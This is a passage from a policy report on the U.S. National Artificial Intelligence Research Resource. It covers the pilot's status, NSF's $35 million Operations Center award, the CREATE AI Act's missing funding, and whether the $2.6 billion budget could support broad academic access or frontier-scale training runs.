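The pilot continued after President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, which had created it. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept the NAIRR and recommended giving researchers more access to companies' computing, models and data through the pilot, according to the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The plan also called for "a lean and sustainable NAIRR operations capability" that could connect a growing number of researchers and educators. Neither recommendation included a funding amount or a capacity target.

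NSF acted on the second recommendation within six weeks. Its call for proposals of 2 September 2025, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, offered a single award of up to $35 million over up to five years for a NAIRR Operations Center. Full proposals were due in February 2026. The pilot's original two years ended in January 2026, but NSF kept it going, and Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* later described the pilot as becoming a permanent part of NSF's work.

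On 1 September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it had won the full $35 million and would run the Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Both centers have long ties to the project, San Diego through the CloudBank portal and Texas through its director, Dan Stanzione, who sat on the Task Force. Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that the Texas team will base the new national portal on software it already uses for its own systems.

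The award averages $7 million a year, which is about 12 percent of the $60 million the Task Force planned for the Operating Entity and less than the $10 million a year it set aside for the portal and connecting resources alone. At the Task Force's ratio of operating costs to resources, 16 to 20 percent, $7 million would be enough to coordinate $35 million to $44 million of resources a year.

The two bodies do not have the same duties, however, so the gap in money is partly a gap in work:

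| Task | Operating Entity, as planned | Operations Center, as funded |
|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | Would not own most of it, but could negotiate cloud contracts | May not buy or operate hardware for research projects |
| Choosing providers | Would help agencies prepare the calls | May not run competitions to select or fund resources |
| Allocating time and supporting users | Would do both from the opening | Existing pilot teams do both at first, with separate funding |
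| Data | Would invest in shared data storage at computing centres | Initially connects data resources that others fund |
| Portal | Would build and run it | Builds and runs it |

The Task Force also wanted federal agencies to choose and pay the providers, so the ban on running competitions is a smaller change than it looks. The important difference is that the Operating Entity was to coordinate computing that the agencies had bought for the NAIRR, whereas the Operations Center inherits the pilot's mix of existing machines and gifts. According to NSF, the Center will also work with other NSF programmes, including one for state and regional AI computing hubs.

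The NAIRR's operations cost more than $7 million a year, because the pilot teams are funded separately. Within 12 months of the award, the Operations Center must replace the pilot's portal and propose how to take over allocation and user support. It could change how those teams work or keep them as they are. It must complete the transfer by month 24, when NSF will review its performance. If it does well and money is available, NSF may renew the award for another five years.

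The planned dates below assume a start in January 2023.

| Step | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot opens | During 2023 | 24 January 2024 |
| Call for an operator | By July 2023 | 2 September 2025 |
| Operator chosen | By January 2024 | 1 September 2026 |
| Portal and first resources open | By October 2024 | Pilot portal in January 2024; permanent portal due by September 2027 |
| Pilot functions pass to the permanent system | Year 2 | Due by September 2028 |
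| Steady state, with at least 18 paid providers | By the fourth year (2026), or late 2028 on the purchase schedule | Not reached by December 2026 |

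## What was funded, and whether $2.6 billion was enough

Congress never enacted the budget. The NAIRR Task Force asked for an authorization of $440 million in each fiscal year from 2023 to 2028. By the end of September 2026, four of those six years, which would have accounted for $1.76 billion, had passed without an authorization. The bills Congress considered borrow heavily from the Task Force's draft but omit the funding.

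### The CREATE AI Act

Two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced the CREATE AI Act (Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence) on 27 July 2023, and a House version followed the next day. AIP's bill tracker of the same name lists 56 Democratic and 12 Republican co-sponsors for the House version. Axios reported that the Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill on 31 July 2024 and the House Science Committee did so in September. But the Senate committee did not formally send its version to the floor until 17 December, less than three weeks before that Congress ended, and the bill lapsed.

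Supporters tried again in the next Congress with H.R. 2385. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved it 29–0, after replacing the whole text with a version offered by the bill's sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte. The committee's page, *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026), lists the bill as "Passed by Full Committee". It appears not to have had a floor vote by December 2026.

Two other bills could establish the NAIRR in law. One is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, which gives the NAIRR one section among several dozen. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* notes that the draft would also override many state AI laws and set safety rules for the most advanced models. Those questions are much harder to settle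 than whether students should have computing time, and they could delay the NAIRR. The other bill, the Senate's S. 4441, would establish the NAIRR in NSF within a year of enactment, according to Congress Docket, a site that summarizes legislation.

### A law without a sum

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), which the committee approved, authorizes no amount. Both Senate versions, printed in *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (U.S. Senate, 2023), had already dropped the Task Force's funding section. Other obligations were also dropped.

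| Provision | Task Force draft, 2023 | Senate bill, 2023 | Senate committee text, 2024 | House committee text, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum authorized | $440M a year, 2023–28 | None | None | None |
| Deadline to establish the NAIRR | 12 months | One year | One year | None; depends on the pilot's success |
| Federal management office | Yes | Yes, with at least three full-time staff | Yes, no minimum staff | Not mentioned |
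| Large AI supercomputer | At least one | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside evaluator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |

The House text requires the director of NSF to establish the NAIRR only "if" the director finds that the pilot succeeded, and it sets no test for success. A director who did not want a NAIRR could decline to make the finding, a choice the Task Force's draft did not allow. Such a refusal looks unlikely at present, since NSF later funded an Operations Center that September.

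The loss of the outside evaluator matters because the organization running the NAIRR would also review it. Under the House text, the Operating Entity publishes annual reports on the NAIRR's performance.

Money and equipment could come from several places. Under the text, federal agencies may provide resources, or funding for resources, "as practicable and appropriate", and the Department of Energy and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) must support the NAIRR with the same qualification. States could also contribute. NSF would have to seek in-kind contributions from universities, companies and non-profit groups. The text does not limit how much of the NAIRR companies may supply, require donors to commit for a fixed period, or provide for gifts of cash. NSF could also charge users for anything beyond a free tier and keep the fees, but the size of the free tier would depend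 partly on how much Congress appropriated.

Under the House text, the Operating Entity would hire experts in computing systems, data science, research design, privacy, ethics and law, all of whom must be US citizens, nationals or lawful permanent residents. That would rule out specialists on temporary visas, a drawback in a field that recruits internationally.

The 2023 Senate bill also reserved "a significant percentage" of computing time for projects on subjects such as safety, privacy and the trustworthiness of AI systems, and gave those projects priority when demand exceeded supply. The Senate committee removed this rule in 2024. With less money, deciding who goes first matters more, and the current House text leaves that decision to NSF.

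### How much the missing number matters

Congress can appropriate money for a programme even if the authorizing law names no sum, so the omission does not mean the NAIRR must rely on donations. Naming a sum would not have guaranteed funding either. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized $81 billion for NSF over five years, but Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, points out that NSF's research account was $7,176.5 million in both fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2026. Widder concludes that NSF received the mission without the authorized money.

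Still, a dollar figure in a bill gives supporters something to defend when appropriators divide up the budget, and the committee knew this. At the same meeting, members argued over funding for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose bill authorized $20 million a year. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew the right amount. The House Science Committee's record shows only two amendments to the NAIRR bill, Obernolte's replacement text and a requirement that the NAIRR's resources work together. The bill went through without a recorded attempt to add a dollar figure, although the Task Force had estimated that the NAIRR would cost $440 million a year.

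The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, gave no estimate for the CREATE AI Act in its year-end summaries. Its *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024) covers some of the House Science Committee's bills from that Congress but not this one, and its matching table for the Senate Commerce Committee omits the act too. Even if the act had been listed, the tables might not have given its cost, because CBO marked most of the other AI bills in them "Not estimated" for spending that depends on later appropriations.

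### What NSF had to spend

In its fiscal 2026 budget request, NSF proposed continuing the pilot as a proof of concept for a "potential fully operational NAIRR". The word "potential" suggests that NSF had still not committed to the full resource, more than two years after the Task Force had planned for work to begin.

NSF's total budget has been in dispute throughout this period. The Trump administration requested $3.9 billion for the agency for fiscal 2026, 56.9 percent below the 2025 level, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. Congress appropriated $8.75 billion instead, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. The administration then requested about $4.0 billion for fiscal 2027. Congress had not settled that year's budget by early December 2026, and the stopgap law keeping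 agencies open was due to expire on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

These totals cover every field NSF supports, so they are the budget a NAIRR could have drawn on, not the amount it received. The full $440 million a year would equal about 6 percent of NSF's research account, but NSF's share of that, about $65 million, would equal 0.9 percent.

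Even 0.9 percent is hard to find in a budget that isn't growing. Widder calculates that NSF's six traditional research directorates, which cover fields such as biology and engineering, lost $860 million between fiscal 2024 and 2026 while the agency's total budget stayed flat. Any new NSF programme now competes directly with them for money.

NSF's clearest financial commitment to the NAIRR alone is $35 million over five years for the Operations Center, about 1.3 percent of the Task Force's budget. The companies' gifts should not be added to that total, because NSF cannot spend them on anything else. The agencies' existing machines are even harder to value, because the agencies bought them for other purposes.

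### Programmes that overlap with the NAIRR

A broader count of federal spending on AI research would give a much higher figure. AAU's *NSF Brief February 2026* (2026), from an association of research universities, reports that NSF spends $700 million a year on training AI researchers and building AI infrastructure. That total includes the NAIRR Pilot, but it also pays for people and programmes that the Task Force left out of its budget.

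NSF has put more into one open-model project, OMAI, than into the Operations Center. NSF is contributing $75 million, and Nvidia $77 million, for the Allen Institute for AI to build fully open models for scientific research. Many NAIRR users may benefit from those models, but the money funds one team, whereas the NAIRR was meant to give thousands of researchers computing time for their own projects.

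NSF's regional AI infrastructure hubs come closer to the original idea because they are meant to expand access to computing for researchers, students and educators through partnerships with state and local governments. The Operations Center is due to work with the hubs, so counting a hub's machine under both the hub and the NAIRR would inflate the total. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, centres on the Department of Energy's laboratories and their priorities, although some university researchers will use the same supercomputers.

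In July 2026 the administration pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed research, as Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. This is the largest figure, nearly twice the NAIRR's six-year cost, but it is also the least comparable because it can pay for many things besides open access to computers. The White House's top science official acknowledged at the same time that total federal research funding would fall in 2027, so some of the pledge may replace research money that universities would otherwise have received.

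### Support for the idea, silence on the price

The political case for the NAIRR rests on need. Obernolte told the committee that advanced research "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies" as its computing requirements grew. The bill has support from groups with different interests, including IEEE-USA, an engineers' organization, and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group for technology companies. But the bill doesn't specify an amount of funding, so their support isn't evidence that $2.6 billion was the right amount.

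In *CREATE AI Act Passes House Committee*, MacKenzie wrote for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that passing the act would "finally give universities, nonprofits and researchers the tools they need". The act alone could not do that, because the computers would still have to be paid for.

Whether $2.6 billion was enough therefore depends on what the money was supposed to achieve.

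### Enough for many modest users

At full capacity, the NAIRR was to give 150,000 people 1,000 hours each on a four-GPU machine. That is six weeks of continuous use, enough for a student to adapt an existing model or a researcher to train a small one. The $375 million a year for resource providers comes to $2,500 per person.

That cost is plausible for machines that universities and laboratories own and keep busy. At Amazon's current on-demand price, the same allocation would cost about $11,000, so $375 million would serve only about 34,000 people a year.

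If each person used about 3,000 node-hours a year, the average on Perlmutter, full capacity would serve between 47,000 and 60,000 people. That is still three to four times the 14,619 researchers with five or more AI papers. So $2.6 billion was a reasonable budget for broad academic access, even if the figure of 150,000 users was optimistic.

### Too thinly spread for the largest training runs

The Task Force used GPT-3 as its reference point for very large projects. The House discussion draft provides a newer one by defining a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

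Converting that threshold into node-hours takes two assumptions. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations a second for this type of calculation, and the newer H100 at 989 trillion. Suppose that a large training run achieves 40 percent of those rates, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. An A100 then performs about 1.25 × 10^14 operations a second, and

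10^26 ÷ (1.25 × 10^14) = 8 × 10^11 seconds

of work for one chip, or about 222 million hours. Divided by four, that is 56 million quad-GPU node-hours.

| One training run of 10^26 operations | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Quad-GPU node-hours | 56 million | 18 million |
| Share of the NAIRR's full yearly capacity | 31 to 40 percent | 10 to 13 percent |
| Chips needed to finish in 90 days | 103,000 | 32,500 |

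One such run on A100s would use as much computing as 89 of the Task Force's GPT-3-scale projects. It would cost $117 million to $150 million at the $2.10 to $2.70 per node-hour that the budget implies. At Amazon's current on-demand price, it would cost about $610 million, more than the NAIRR's entire yearly budget.

The total budget could have paid for a run like this occasionally, but the size of each machine is a tighter limit. Under the award cap, one provider could spend about $90 million on hardware. The budget implies a price of $12,000 to $16,000 per A100, so that would buy 5,700 to 7,300 of them. A machine of that size would need three and a half to four and a half years to reach 10^26 operations, which is most of its working life. Newer chips would shorten the run, but not by enough. If an H100 cost twice as much as an A100, $90 million would buy half as many chips, and the run would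 still take more than two years.

Finishing in 90 days would take about 32,500 H100s. At the A100's implied price, they would cost $400 million to $510 million, and H100s cost more than A100s. Splitting a full $750 million cohort between equipment and operations, as the Task Force advised, would leave about $340 million for equipment. So the agencies could not have bought this machine even if they had dropped the cap and given one provider all $750 million.

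The pilot falls further short. CSET estimates that the pilot's early systems were equivalent to about 5,000 H100s. Even if every other project had stopped, a single run would have taken about 19 months on those systems, and in practice no run could have been split efficiently across so many separate machines.

### Parity with the leading companies was never on offer

The 10^26 threshold marks where the frontier begins. If the NAIRR had spent all of its providers' money on A100 time at the implied price, it could have paid for two or three threshold runs a year. A company competing at the frontier also pays for failed runs, smaller experiments and the computers that serve its customers. The discussion draft treats a frontier developer as "large" once its yearly revenue passes $500 million. Even the smallest such company would take in more each year than the whole NAIRR was to cost per year,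 though revenue is not the same as spending on computers.

The $2.6 billion budget was much too small to match the companies. Matching them would have meant building one or two enormous machines for a handful of teams, and the Task Force had good reason not to propose that. Most of the researchers it wanted to reach had no use for training runs of that size. They needed enough computing to test ideas and a way to study models too expensive for them to build.

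Open models may be a cheaper way to meet the second need. The $152 million for OMAI is about the cost of one threshold run at the NAIRR's implied price, and any number of researchers can examine the results. But they will have to work with one team's choices of data and design, and someone has to train another model to find out what happens when those choices change.
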